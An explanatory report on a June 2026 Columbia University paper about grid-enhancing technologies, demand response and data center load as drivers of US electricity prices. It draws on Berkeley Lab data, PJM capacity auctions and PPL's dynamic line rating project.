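# The June 2026 Columbia University paper on grid-enhancing technologies, demand response and data center electricity prices

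## What the June 2026 paper says and who wrote it

Data centers, which house the computers that run AI and other online services, are adding to US electricity demand just as household power prices have begun to outpace inflation. On June 23, 2026, the Center on Global Energy Policy, a research institute at Columbia University in New York, published a short paper on the problem, *Electricity Affordability and Load Growth*. In it, Millican, Arent and Sandalow (2026) argue that grid-enhancing technologies (GETs) and demand response could ease the pressure soon. GETs are equipment and software that let existing power lines carry more electricity. In demand response, customers use less power when the grid is under strain.

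The paper is from Columbia, not Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research laboratory in California. The trade news site Utility Dive covered the paper the same day and mentioned Berkeley Lab because the Columbia authors took most of their price data from one of the lab's reports. The article also cited the lab's separate forecast of data center demand from the week before, the *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026).

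Robin Millican directs research programs at the center and came there from Breakthrough Energy, the clean-energy organization that Bill Gates founded. Douglas Arent spent nearly thirty years at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory. David Sandalow is a former acting Under Secretary of Energy. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, supported the work, and the paper states that its views are not necessarily those of Google.org, the center or the university. The funding is relevant because Google is among the largest builders of data centers. The paper's central finding, that structural faults in the power system and not demand growth alone push prices up, is favorable to a company that adds to demand. But the price data behind the finding come from Berkeley Lab, and the paper also calls for large new customers to bear a fair share of the system's costs, which would cost Google money.

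The Center on Global Energy Policy's website labels the paper a white paper, while the PDF and the center's announcement call it a commentary. Commentary is the better word because Millican and colleagues ran no model of their own. They explain in their notes that, unless they indicate otherwise, their data come from a 2026 report on retail prices by Berkeley Lab and the Brattle Group, a consulting firm. The rest comes from press releases, news articles and other people's studies. This fits the larger project's plan to convene experts and pool existing literature, as described on the center's *Electricity Price Research* page.

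The experts met at three roundtables, in New York on December 17, 2025, in Washington on February 5, 2026, and in Austin on March 19, 2026. *Drivers of Electricity Prices and Load Growth in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Arent and Sandalow, 2026) summarizes what the regulators, utility executives, academics, policymakers and technology-company representatives said, without naming the speakers. Google.org also supported this summary. The participants said that large electricity customers had not been a main cause of price increases and had lowered prices in some places, but they expected growing demand to raise prices in the future. The summary is a fair guide to what informed people in the industry believe, but it is not evidence of how much any measure would save.

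### The parts of an electricity bill

US households paid an average of 17.30 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2025, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Factors affecting electricity prices*. Most of that price covers energy (the electricity itself), capacity (keeping power plants on standby), transmission (long-distance lines) and distribution (local lines).

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates sales of power for resale across state lines and the rates for interstate transmission (Congressional Research Service, 2026). State and local regulators oversee distribution and the final price to the customer. In some states they regulate the whole price, while in others the market sets the generation part and the state regulates only the wires. FERC does not regulate these sales and rates in most of Texas, because the grid there is not synchronized with those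 of other states.

The last column of the table shows what the wholesale parts cost in PJM, the grid operator for 13 mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and Washington, DC. The figures come from the *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor. A megawatt-hour is 1,000 kilowatt-hours, somewhat more than a typical US home uses in a month.

| Part | What it pays for | Main regulator | Cost in PJM per megawatt-hour, January to July 2026 |
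|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Electricity as plants generate it, fuel included | FERC for wholesale sales, states for retail | $75.47 |
| Capacity | A commitment to be available at future peaks | FERC, where a capacity market exists | $19.34 |
| Transmission | Lines of 69 kilovolts and above | FERC | $19.38 |
| Distribution | Neighborhood lines, typically 35 kilovolts or less | State or local regulators | Not a wholesale cost |

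Including some small items, the wholesale total was $116.53, up 46.5 percent from the same months of 2025. Energy costs accounted for the largest part of the rise, and a severe winter storm in late January contributed heavily to their increase. Capacity costs rose fastest, by 138.5 percent. Monitoring Analytics calculated that the total would have been $10.48 lower without the effect of data center demand on capacity prices.

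Household electricity bills rarely list transmission charges separately. FERC's *What is electricity transmission?* points out that this makes it hard to tell how much of an increase those charges caused.

### Why full lines and high peaks cost money

*RTO in America*, FERC's guide to wholesale markets, gives an example of how the last few megawatts of demand can raise the price of all the electricity sold. Three power plants bid to supply electricity for an hour. Plant A offers 600 megawatts at $50 per megawatt-hour, plant B 300 megawatts at $100, and plant C 150 megawatts at $150. The grid operator uses the cheapest plants first and pays every plant that runs the price bid by the most expensive one needed. If demand is 500 megawatts, the price is $50. At 825 megawatts it is $100, and at 975 megawatts all three plants receive $150.

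If customers cut their use in that last hour by 75 megawatts, plants A and B can meet demand on their own and the price drops to $100. The total payment for the hour falls from $146,250 to $90,000, a 38 percent saving from an 8 percent cut in use. This is how demand response can lower costs, though the effect is smaller in real markets, which have hundreds of plants with much smaller price steps between them, and where many utilities own plants or buy power on long contracts. Demand response can also reduce capacity costs. In PJM and three other regions, a capacity market pays plants in advance to be available at future peaks, so a lower expected peak means less capacity to pay for.

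In the same example, suppose customers need 500 megawatts, but the line from plant A can carry only 400. Plant A could generate all 500 for $25,000 an hour, but because of the line's limit, plant B has to produce the last 100 at twice the price. This raises the cost of production to $30,000 an hour. The extra $5,000 an hour is the congestion cost, and a device that raised the line's limit to 500 megawatts would remove it.

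The price at the customers' end of the line is now $100, so they pay $50,000 instead of $25,000, less any credits the grid operator returns to them. Even in this simple example, the cost of running the system differs from the total on customers' bills, and published savings may refer to either. Arent, Heath and Kaufman (2026) put national congestion costs at $5 billion to $20 billion a year in *Unlocking Transmission Efficiency through Grid Enhancement Solutions*, a white paper that the same Columbia center published in March.

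### The argument by time horizon

Millican and colleagues observe that new demand can raise or lower electricity prices. Much of a utility's spending on plants and wires is fixed, so where the grid has spare capacity, a new customer spreads that cost over more kilowatt-hours and the price of each one falls. Berkeley Lab's state data include cases of this. Where there is no spare capacity, the utility must build at today's high equipment prices, and everyone may pay more. On this view, a data center's effect on prices depends on how much spare capacity there is when it arrives, and the near-term measures are ways of finding more.

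They are near-term because the alternative is so slow. An average transmission project takes a decade, and construction of new high-voltage lines has fallen to roughly a fifth of its level in the early 2010s. In the meantime the authors would use the following:

- Dynamic line rating, which sets a line's limit from actual weather and line conditions instead of fixed worst-case assumptions. PPL Electric in Pennsylvania is the main US example.
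- Advanced power flow control, devices that push electricity off full lines and onto emptier parallel ones, as Britain's National Grid has done.
- Advanced conductors, wires (some with carbon-fiber cores) that can nearly double a line's capacity on the existing towers. Other authors class these separately from GETs.
- Data center flexibility, in which data centers postpone or reduce computing at peak hours. DCFlex, a collaboration of 53 utilities, grid operators and technology companies, has run pilots in Arizona, North Carolina and France.
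- A duty on grid planners to consider GETs, which FERC introduced in 2024 with its Order 1920.
- Disclosure of how heavily transmission owners use their lines.

All the evidence Rivera Rivota and colleagues offer for demand response concerns data centers. They give no figures for the older programs that pay factories, shops and households to use less power. They write that, according to roundtable participants, most of the largest data center operators had so far resisted firm commitments to reduce their use, in part because these companies expect power to be available 99.999 percent of the time. The participants thought it might work to offer a faster grid connection to customers that agree to be flexible.

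For the medium term, the authors discuss regulatory changes. Utilities earn a return on what they build, so they have little reason to get more out of what they already have. One remedy under discussion would tie their earnings to results. The authors also discuss cost allocation, or which customers pay when a data center needs new grid equipment. FERC was considering a proposal to charge large customers the full cost of the upgrades they trigger. States were trying contracts that require a data center to pay for a minimum amount of power whether it uses it or not, and to pay a fee if it leaves early.

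The third medium-term reform concerns the queues in which new power plants wait for a grid connection. Millican and colleagues argue that when connection and construction take years, high capacity prices mostly benefit existing plants rather than attracting new ones. They propose letting projects that are ready to build go first, studying neighboring projects together so they share the cost of upgrades, and shortening permitting. Texas has gone furthest, charging non-refundable fees of about $50,000 per megawatt to discourage speculative requests.

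The authors write that the capacity market "is pricing scarcity correctly", though participants in their roundtables suspected that the demand forecasts behind PJM's capacity prices were too high, perhaps by a factor of two or three. If the participants were right, customers are paying in part for a shortage that may never come, and better forecasts would save money without any work on power lines.

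The long-term part of the argument has little to do with data centers. Storm repairs, wildfire prevention and cybersecurity add to the cost of power. To avoid larger losses later, the authors favor spending earlier on stronger lines in risky corridors, buried lines where fires are likely, and more connections between regions so that they can share reserves. They cite a University of California, Berkeley estimate that fires from vegetation striking power lines would have cost 4.5 times as much in 2022 and 2023 if the utility PG&E had not worked to prevent them. They also suggest that Congress consider federal reinsurance, or limits on liability, for utilities that meet safety standards and still face wildfire claims.

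### What the savings figures measure

The paper does not estimate how much GETs or demand response would lower a customer's bill. Its only savings figures for households are two utilities' projections about contracts with data centers. NIPSCO, in Indiana, expects its agreements with Amazon to save residential customers $7 to $9 a month by 2032, and DTE, in Detroit, projects a possible 8 percent reduction in residential costs. Both projections concern the medium-term question of who pays for what, and the authors acknowledge that neither saving has happened yet.

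Readers cannot add up the figures for the near-term measures to get an overall estimate, because the figures measure different things. PPL's saving of more than $50 million is congestion cost avoided on its own lines. National Grid expects to save £20 million a year from dynamic line rating. The largest number, $180 billion by 2050, is a modeled saving for the whole US power system, from a study of advanced conductors rather than GETs in general. The Arizona pilot's 10 to 40 percent flexibility is a share of computing work, with no dollar value attached. How much of these savings would reach households depends on rates and contracts that the paper does not analyze.

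The evidence is also less independent than the June paper makes it look. Arent and colleagues wrote in March that "few independent evaluations of these technologies exist" and that the case for them relied on reports from pilot projects. They named the source of each claim: PPL for its own congestion savings, National Grid for its power flow devices, a supplier of line-rating equipment for results in Belgium, and a conductor manufacturer for results in California and Texas. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, and a utility is well placed to know what congestion on its lines costs, but these companies were reporting on their own projects or products. The June paper, which Arent also co-wrote, repeats the PPL and power flow results as fact and leaves out the warning about the lack of independent evaluations.

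## What Berkeley Lab found about prices and data center demand

Berkeley Lab published three reports in 2026 that bear on the Columbia argument. The price analysis, from April, covers what customers have paid and why. The data center report from June estimates how much electricity the industry will use by 2030. *Speed to Power*, also from June, lists ways to connect large loads to the grid faster. (A large load is a single very large electricity customer, such as a data center.)

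### What pushed prices up in 2025

After inflation, the average US retail electricity price in 2025 was 3 percent higher than in 2019 but 6 percent lower than in 2010, Utility Dive (2026) reported from the April analysis. The share of household income spent on electricity was close to the lowest on record.

Price changes varied widely by region. Between 2019 and 2025, the inflation-adjusted price rose by more than 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in California, more than 4 cents in Maine, and more than 2 cents in New York, New Jersey, Maryland and three New England states. Without adjusting for inflation, residential prices rose 33 percent over the period, compared with 26 percent for commercial customers and 27 percent for industrial ones.

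Millican and colleagues report that the average residential price rose 6 percent in 2025, more than twice the rate of inflation, and 2.6 percent in real terms. These figures are inconsistent, because a 6 percent rise at more than twice the rate of inflation would be a real increase of about 3 percent or more. Utility Dive gives 2.6 percent as the increase in US rates generally, so they probably combined a residential figure with one for all customers. They also write that a third of American households spend more than 5 percent of their income on electricity. According to Utility Dive, the figure is a third of households earning less than $50,000 a year, which is a much smaller group and fits better with bills near a record low share of income.

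The April analysis lists the main causes of price changes in each state. Fuel and wholesale power costs were a factor in 21 states, distribution costs in 16, spending on power plants in 11, transmission in 11, and the recovery of storm costs in 9. A state can have several causes, and the counts do not measure how many cents each one added. They also do not show how much data centers contributed, because demand growth is not counted separately and affects prices through the other causes. For example, a data center that pushes up the price in a capacity auction raises wholesale costs, and one that needs a new high-voltage line raises transmission costs.

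Equipment prices have also risen. Since 2019, producer prices have increased 89 percent for transformers, 77 percent for switchgear (the equipment that switches and protects circuits) and 152 percent for wire and cable. After inflation, investor-owned utilities increased their spending on power plants by 13 percent in 2023, 13 percent in 2024 and 22 percent in 2025, or 56 percent over the three years. Customers pay for such investments over decades, so most of this cost has yet to reach their bills.

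The same utilities asked state regulators for $18 billion in rate increases in 2025, the most since the mid-1980s. Over the past five years, regulators have approved about 64 percent of the money utilities requested. At that rate, they would approve about $11.5 billion of the $18 billion, or roughly 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour spread over all US electricity use. Customers of investor-owned utilities would pay somewhat more per kilowatt-hour, because public utilities and cooperatives supply part of that electricity.

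Berkeley Lab's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026), the July update of the analysis, still covers data only through the end of 2025. Millican and colleagues add that prices rose broadly in early 2026, with the largest increases in PJM and the Southeast.

### Why new demand can lower or raise the price

In its April analysis, Berkeley Lab found that in the states where demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2025, the average electricity price for all customers generally fell, by more than one cent per kilowatt-hour after inflation. Nebraska, New Mexico and North Dakota took on large industrial or data center customers while their real prices declined.

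An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen, and how the opposite can. Each year, a utility has fixed costs of $600 million for its plants and wires and sells 10 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 10 billion kilowatt-hours, of electricity. The fixed costs come to 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, and fuel and other variable costs add 4 cents, so the price is 10 cents. Then a data center starts buying 2 TWh a year.

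| Case | Fixed costs per year | Sales | Fixed cost per kWh | Variable cost per kWh | Price per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $600 million | 10 TWh | 6 cents | 4 cents | 10 cents |
| The grid has room for it | $600 million | 12 TWh | 5 cents | 4 cents | 9 cents |
| The utility must build for it | $900 million | 12 TWh | 7.5 cents | 4 cents | 11.5 cents |

Existing customers gain from the data center's arrival if it adds less than $120 million a year in new fixed costs, and lose if it adds more. If the near-term measures in the Columbia paper, such as better use of existing lines or a data center's willingness to cut its demand at peak times, reduced those costs from $300 million to less than $120 million, the price would fall instead of rising.

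In the table, everyone pays the same price. If the utility charged the data center for the whole $300 million, the data center would pay 19 cents per kilowatt-hour and everyone else would still pay 10. So the effect on households depends on the rules for sharing costs as well as how much the utility has to build.

Falling sales magnified price increases in California, New York and New England, according to the April analysis. All three have added a lot of rooftop solar and batteries since 2019. Customers who generate their own power buy less from the utility, while the cost of the wires stays much the same.

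The state data are weaker evidence than the example may suggest. Large customers look for cheap power, so some of the fast-growing states may have attracted demand because their prices were low or falling. Millican and colleagues attribute the declines in the three states to abundant low-cost wind and solar power, along with the spreading of fixed costs. A state without spare cheap generation could not count on the same result. Equipment prices matter too, since a utility that has to build now pays far more for a transformer than it paid for those already in service.

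### How much electricity data centers may need

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7 percent of the country's electricity. Its central estimate for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8 percent. The full range is 521 to 843 TWh, or 9.5 to 15.3 percent.

The bottom-up method starts from computing equipment rather than from projects that developers have announced. The researchers used market research firms' figures for past and expected server shipments to estimate how many servers would be running each year, assuming in the central case that AI servers last five years. They multiplied the number of servers of each type by the average power that type draws, added storage and networking equipment, and multiplied the total by a factor for cooling and electrical losses. That factor averages 1.36 in 2030, so for every 100 kilowatt-hours the equipment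 uses, the building uses another 36.

The least certain part is the average power of an AI server, which the report calculates as follows:

Average power = (operating power × utilization) + (idle power × (1 − utilization))

Utilization is the share of a server's computing capability in use, averaged over the year. It is about 80 percent for servers that train AI models. It is much lower for inference, in which a trained model answers users' requests, because companies install enough servers for the busiest moments and many sit idle the rest of the time. In the central case, utilization for inference is 20 percent in 2030. The lab's previous report, from 2024, assumed 40 percent.

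Because AI servers spend so much time waiting, their idle power has a large effect on the estimate. The central case assumes that an idle AI server draws 20 percent of its maximum power, based on measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Some industry experts told the researchers that the true share could be as high as 50 percent, because operators keep servers in a more active state so they respond quickly. A hardware architect at a large chip company supported the 20 percent figure. When the researchers raised both idle power and inference utilization to 30 percent, the estimate for 2030 rose to 782 TWh, the largest change in any of their four single-issue scenarios. In other scenarios, the estimate fell to 578 TWh with 15 percent fewer AI chips and to 590 TWh with a four-year server life.

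Chip shipments are also uncertain. Recent forecasts of the number of AI chips shipped in 2030 are up to half below earlier ones, while revenue forecasts have risen, because the market is moving toward fewer, more powerful chips. The central case also counts every custom AI chip in the world as installed in the US, because there are no data on how many went elsewhere. The report projects what data centers would use on the industry's present course. It does not model a shortage of grid power, so the total would be lower if utilities could not connect data centers in time.

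Other forecasters disagree about the pace. The International Energy Agency used a broadly similar method in early 2025 and estimated about 430 TWh for 2030. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, estimates roughly 390 to 800 TWh.

Data centers account for only a third of the expected growth in US electricity use from 2024 to 2030, which may be the more useful finding for understanding prices. The lab took its national total from a North American Electric Reliability Corporation forecast. If that forecast is right, other demand would grow by 926 TWh, and utilities would face a good deal of new spending even if data centers stopped growing.

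A forecast of annual electricity use also does not show how large the grid has to be. Spread evenly over the year, 649 TWh is an average draw of 74 gigawatts. Data center operators request much larger connections than they use on average, partly to leave a margin for backup and maintenance. The lab assumes that average use is about half of connection capacity, so data centers would need 148 gigawatts of capacity in 2030. The lab warns that this is not the same as the amount of new generation required.

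### Faster connections for large loads

*Speed to Power* (Kahrl and Frick, 2026) describes 41 possible ways to shorten the wait for a connection, in five areas: load forecasting, interconnection, utility procurement, markets and operations, and cost allocation and ratemaking. Kahrl and Frick offer these as options for regulators, not recommendations. The US Department of Energy funded the work.

None of the 41 options is a grid-enhancing technology (GET), so the report does not add to the evidence for GETs. Their absence doesn't show that they are ineffective, because the list mostly covers rules, contracts and procedures, and it also leaves out permitting and the queues for new power plants. The report is much more useful on flexible connections.

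A large customer normally receives firm service. The utility studies how much generation and wire capacity it needs to supply the customer in every hour of the year, builds whatever is missing, and charges the cost to the new customer or to all customers. Studies and construction can take years. American Transmission Company, a transmission owner in the upper Midwest, expects its studies to take 6 to 18 months and any line extension to take another 18 to 60 months.

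Under non-firm service the customer connects sooner and agrees to reduce its use when capacity is short. In slides for a July webinar, Kahrl and Frick distinguish three forms of it:

- In a temporary arrangement, the customer cuts its use when the grid operator tells it to, and moves to normal service once the upgrades are complete. The Southwest Power Pool, the grid operator for much of the central US, has a program of this kind.
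- In a permanent arrangement with preset limits, the customer and the utility agree in advance on how much the customer may draw.
- In a permanent arrangement without preset limits, the customer uses the transmission system only when it has room, and the operator can order cuts at any time.

These arrangements make accepting cuts a condition of connecting early, whereas ordinary demand response usually pays customers that already have full service to use less. After FERC ordered PJM to offer such service for data centers that share a site with a power plant, PJM has discussed a version in which it would cut their supply before calling on demand response from other customers.

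Non-firm service could affect prices because planners may leave the customer out of the forecasts they use to decide how many plants and lines the region needs. In the worked example, that would avoid much of the extra $300 million. Kahrl and Frick expect new rates for large loads and streamlined connection procedures to take one or two years, but they class non-firm transmission service as a structural change that needs more preparation. *Beyond the Bottleneck* (2026), Berkeley Lab's announcement of the report, also lists it among the longer-term options because methods and procedures for it do not yet exist. The Columbia paper, by contrast, treats data center flexibility as a near-term measure. A data center may well be able to reduce its computing within minutes, but customers save on plants and wires only if grid planners can count on that reduction, and the rules for that will take longer.

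Better forecasting is one of the simpler options. Developers often file requests for the same project in several places, or for projects they never build, so some utilities and grid operators count only part of the power requested. They adjust for delays, possible cancellations, sites that use less power than requested, and the time a site takes to reach full size. Even after such adjustments, PJM's 2026 forecast added 39 gigawatts for large loads by 2030 and 87 gigawatts by 2040, on a system with a peak of 154 gigawatts.

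### Why prices rose in PJM

In PJM, these forecasts directly affect the price of capacity. For each delivery year, which runs from June to May, PJM estimates the highest demand it will have to meet and adds a reserve for breakdowns and extreme weather. It discounts each plant's capacity for the times the plant is likely to be unavailable, and calls the result unforced capacity. Plant owners, and customers who can provide demand response, offer capacity at a price. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and compares them with a demand curve, a schedule of how much it will pay at each level of reserves, with higher prices when capacity is scarce. PJM pays every accepted bidder the price at which the offers meet the curve, as in the energy market.

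The auction for 2025/26 set a price of about $270 per megawatt-day in most of the region, up from about $29 a year earlier. Energy Central's *A Freezing Summer in Valley Forge?* gives the 2026/27 price as $329.17, the maximum under FERC's cap. At that price, one megawatt earns its owner about $120,000 a year. PJM bought 134,311 megawatts, so the total cost was about $16.1 billion.

How much a customer pays per kilowatt-hour depends on how steady its demand is. If one customer uses a full megawatt at peak but only 0.6 megawatts on average, a price of $329.17 per megawatt-day works out to about 2.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. A customer that draws one megawatt around the clock, as a data center nearly does, would pay about 1.4 cents. (Both figures leave out the extra charge for reserves.)

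The price for 2027/28 was $333.44, according to The Power Bill, an investor newsletter. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* that the July 2026 auction for 2028/29 reached the cap again and the reserve shortfall grew. PJM bought 138,318 megawatts (PJM Interconnection, *PJM Capacity Auction Procures 138,318 MW of Generation Resources*, 2026), only 3 percent more than two auctions earlier.

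These results make it harder to accept the Columbia paper's statement that the capacity market puts the right price on scarcity. Once the price reaches the cap, a bigger shortage cannot raise it. Julia Hoos of the consulting firm Aurora Energy told Howland that the current system fails to bring in new capacity or encourage demand response, which she called the two things most needed. In August, PJM asked FERC to approve a separate "backstop" auction to fill the gap, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*. PJM told FERC that data center demand could grow by 70 gigawatts by 2038, and that the plan would succeed only if states protected their retail customers from cost shifts.

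The higher capacity prices began to reach customers in June 2025, when new supply contracts in the mid-Atlantic states began to include them, according to the research firm Rhodium Group. Berkeley Lab expected capacity payments to add about 1.5 cents per kilowatt-hour to wholesale costs in PJM over 2025 and 2026 together. That equals about 9 percent of the average US household electricity price.

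Millican and colleagues report PJM's 1.5 cents correctly, but they also write that capacity payments added nearly 1 cent to wholesale costs nationally in 2025, with another 0.6 cents to come in 2026. This cannot be right, because one cent on every kilowatt-hour in the US would be about $40 billion a year, more than twice what PJM's entire 2026/27 auction cost, and large parts of the country have no capacity market. They almost certainly mistook PJM's yearly increases for national ones, since the two numbers add up to roughly PJM's 1.5 cents.

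### How far data centers are to blame

Howland (2026) reported in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* that, according to PJM's market monitor, data centers accounted for $6.3 billion of the latest auction's cost and nearly half of the $63.6 billion combined cost of the last four. The monitor traced $10.48 per megawatt-hour to data centers in the first seven months of 2026, or about one cent per kilowatt-hour. That is a little over half of the capacity cost and 9 percent of the wholesale total.

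These estimates compare actual costs with what they would have been without data center demand. Because the auctions buy capacity for future years, part of the cost comes from data centers not yet built. The price cap also holds the estimates down, because once the price reaches the cap, more demand worsens the shortage without raising the auction's cost.

Nationally, though, other research largely fits the view from Columbia's roundtables that large customers have not been a main cause of price increases. In *Caught in the Current*, Rhodium Group's study of price drivers, Donohoo-Vallett, King and colleagues (2026) point to a possible end to the era of consistently cheap natural gas and to growing spending on power lines, which they attribute to grid expansion, inflation and extreme weather. They also find that the drivers vary by region. The Center on Global Energy Policy's literature review,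 *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, lists demand growth as one of several regional factors, alongside grid replacement, storms, wildfires and gas prices. Between 2019 and 2025, real prices fell in Iowa, Nebraska and Nevada and rose sharply in California, Maine and Maryland.

The national view and the monitor's estimate can both be true. Half of $63.6 billion, spread over four years, is about $8 billion a year. Divided by all the electricity Americans use, that is less than 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is small compared with the cost of fuel or new wires. But only PJM's customers pay it, and for them the effect is about five times as large, so the national average is a poor guide to a household's bill in Ohio. The $8 billion also includes only the effect on PJM's capacity market, not whatever data centers add to energy prices or the cost of lines,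 in PJM or elsewhere.

Even within PJM, other costs are rising. The Pennsylvania Independent Fiscal Office's *Pennsylvania Electricity Update* (2026) finds that the average "price to compare", the supply price that residential customers can compare with other offers, is 15 percent higher in 2026 than in 2025. The office attributes the recent increases largely to wholesale energy costs and also mentions distribution upgrades.

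SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI chips and data centers, challenges the monitor more directly. In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) mainly blame the way PJM designs its auction and models supply and demand. They rebuilt the study that PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and estimate that errors in it cost the region's 66 million residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027, or about $180 each. The firm has a commercial interest here because it sells the grid model behind this estimate, and its readers include data center investors. Still, the argument is serious, because the amount PJM decides to buy strongly affects the price.

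The $12 billion and the monitor's figure can't be added together, and neither refutes the other. The three power plants in FERC's example show why. Plants A and B can together supply 900 megawatts, and anything beyond that requires plant C, which raises the price for everyone from $100 to $150. If ordinary demand is 850 megawatts, data centers add 50, and a modeling error adds another 50, the total is 950 megawatts and the price is $150. Removing either the data centers or the error would bring the price back to $100, so an analyst who studies only one of them will attribute the whole $50 increase to it.

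Berkeley Lab's national estimate gives some support to the roundtable participants' suspicion that PJM's demand forecast may also be a source of error. In the lab's central case, the average draw of all US data centers grows by about 52 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030. PJM forecasts 39 gigawatts of added large loads by 2030, which would be three-quarters of that growth in a region with 13 of the 50 states. The comparison is rough, because PJM forecasts peaks and includes large customers other than data centers, and because its region includes northern Virginia, which has the largest concentration of data centers in the world. But if other regions' forecasts are similarly high, they cannot all be right.

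## Dynamic line ratings at PPL Electric in Pennsylvania

The Columbia paper's main American example of dynamic line rating is PPL Electric Utilities, which serves about 1.4 million customers in eastern and central Pennsylvania. PPL began using dynamic ratings on three congested lines in 2022 and claims savings from them.

### How weather limits a power line

Current heats a wire because the metal resists it, and sunlight adds more heat. Wind carries heat away, and the wire also radiates heat. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the more current a line carries, the hotter it gets and the more it sags, which brings it closer to trees, roads and buildings. Utilities therefore set a maximum temperature for each line. The thermal limit is the current that would hold the wire at that temperature.

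At that point the wire gains heat as fast as it loses it. For each meter of wire:

I² × R + solar heating = convective cooling + radiative cooling

Here I is the current and R is the resistance of one meter of wire. Solving for the current gives the limit:

I = √((convective cooling + radiative cooling − solar heating) / R)

The table's figures come from standard engineering formulas for a common steel-core aluminum wire, 28 millimeters thick, in strong sun. The wire's maximum temperature is 100°C, and its resistance at that temperature is 0.000094 ohms per meter. Heat is in watts per meter.

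| Weather | Convective cooling | Radiative cooling | Solar heating | Current limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40°C, still air | 42 | 39 | 22 | 790 amps |
| 40°C, light breeze (0.6 meters per second) | 82 | 39 | 22 | 1,030 amps |
| 20°C, same light breeze | 109 | 48 | 22 | 1,200 amps |
| 20°C, stronger breeze (2 meters per second) | 210 | 48 | 22 | 1,590 amps |

In still, hot air, net cooling is 42 + 39 − 22 = 59 watts per meter. Dividing by 0.000094 and taking the square root gives about 790 amps. On the cool day with the stronger breeze, net cooling is four times as great, so the wire can carry twice the current. Most of the difference comes from the wind, which the table assumes blows straight across the line. Wind blowing along the line cools it much less.

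Utilities often set one static rating for summer and another for winter. A utility that assumed 40°C and a light breeze would limit this line to 1,030 amps all summer. An ambient-adjusted rating changes hourly with the forecast air temperature but still assumes a light breeze, so on the cool day it would be 1,200 amps. A dynamic rating also accounts for wind, which raises the limit to 1,590 amps. A dynamic rating can also be lower than the other two. In still air at 40°C, the true limit is 790 amps, so a static rating of 1,030 would let the wire overheat.

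In this example, the dynamic rating is 54 percent above the static rating but only 32 percent above the ambient-adjusted rating. The second comparison matters more for new projects because federal rules now require ambient-adjusted ratings. PJM began adopting them in March 2026, Energy Central reported.

### From the wire to the power market

*Dynamic Line Ratings Operations Integration*, by three PPL engineers (Lehmann, Rosenberger and Elko, 2022), describes how a rating gets from the line to PJM. Sensors on the wire measure its current and vibration. Software from Ampacimon, a Belgian supplier, works out the wire's sag from the vibration and combines the readings with weather data to calculate how much current the line can carry. PPL's control system then checks the circuit breakers, switches and other equipment at each end of the line, and caps the rating at the lowest of their limits.

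PPL sends the result to PJM for use in real-time operations and in the market, along with forecasts for the next 24 to 48 hours. If two or more sensors stop reporting, the software falls back on a simpler rating based on air temperature. If the whole system fails, the control room uses ambient-adjusted ratings from a table.

The forecasts matter because PJM schedules many plants a day ahead. A forecast needs a safety margin in case the wind drops, and a wide margin reduces the added capacity. On lines where wind is especially hard to predict, the margin could make dynamic ratings impractical, according to FERC's *Implementation of Dynamic Line Ratings* (2024), a notice of possible new rules.

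### Three lines for about $1 million

In the spring of 2020, PPL chose three 230-kilovolt lines for dynamic line ratings: the 14.2-mile Juniata–Cumberland line in south-central Pennsylvania and two lines between Susquehanna and Harwood in the northeast. It had sensors on all three by the end of that year. Testing, security work and changes to the control room took almost two more years, and the ratings went live on October 6, 2022.

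That is slower than PPL had expected. ESIG's *Dynamic Line Rating* (2021), a set of slides by PPL and Ampacimon, put the time needed at "months", and Lehmann and colleagues later estimated about a year. Further lines should take less time, since the software and procedures now exist, but a utility starting from nothing may need more than two years.

The project put 18 sensors on 31 miles of line for about $1 million, according to FERC. PPL had considered replacing the wires, which would have cost about $500,000 a mile and added 34 percent to capacity, and rebuilding the lines, which would have cost $2 million to $3 million a mile and added 106 percent. It expected the sensors to add 10 to 30 percent. In 2022, it measured gains over ambient-adjusted ratings of about 17 percent in normal operation and 8.5 to 16.5 percent for the emergency ratings that operators use for limited periods.

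### Where the savings figures come from

Millican and colleagues write that dynamic ratings cut congestion by up to 65 percent on PPL's monitored lines and saved over $50 million in congestion costs. They cite an article in the magazine IEEE Spectrum. Arent and colleagues give the same figures but cite comments that PPL filed with FERC in February 2024.

FERC's summary of those comments contains neither figure. PPL reported that congestion costs on the Juniata–Cumberland line fell 98 percent, from about $66 million in winter 2021–22 to about $1.6 million in winter 2022–23. It also reported that congestion on the Susquehanna–Harwood lines, which had cost $12 million a year, disappeared. The Miami Herald's *Transmission lines, the arteries of the power grid, need more room to breathe* (2026) gives a third version, in which PPL calculated that consumers saved $65 million in congestion costs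 and that the utility avoided building a $50 million line.

The most likely explanation is that someone mistook $65 million for 65 percent, and the cost of the line PPL did not build for a saving in congestion. If so, the Columbia paper understates what PPL claims.

But PPL's figures are a poor measure of how much the sensors reduced congestion costs. PPL compared the second winter's costs with the first winter's, not with an estimate of what they would have been without the sensors. Congestion also depends on fuel prices, the weather, and which plants and lines are out of service. Grid Strategies' *2023 Transmission Congestion Report* finds that gas prices and extreme weather drove up US congestion costs in 2022, and that costs fell back to about their 2021 level in 2023. PPL (2020) had itself noted that real-time constraints often come from temporary outages and changes in the generation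 mix.

The first winter looks exceptional. PJM's planning model put congestion on the Juniata–Cumberland line at only $5.77 million in 2025 and $6.39 million in 2028, according to PPL Electric Utilities (2022). PPL itself forecast $23.5 million for all three lines combined in 2025. Planning models tend to miss the unexpected outages that cause the worst congestion, so a normal year may cost more than they predict, but $66 million in one winter on one line is far above either forecast. FERC nevertheless added up the reductions on the PPL lines and described the total, about $77 million, as annual.

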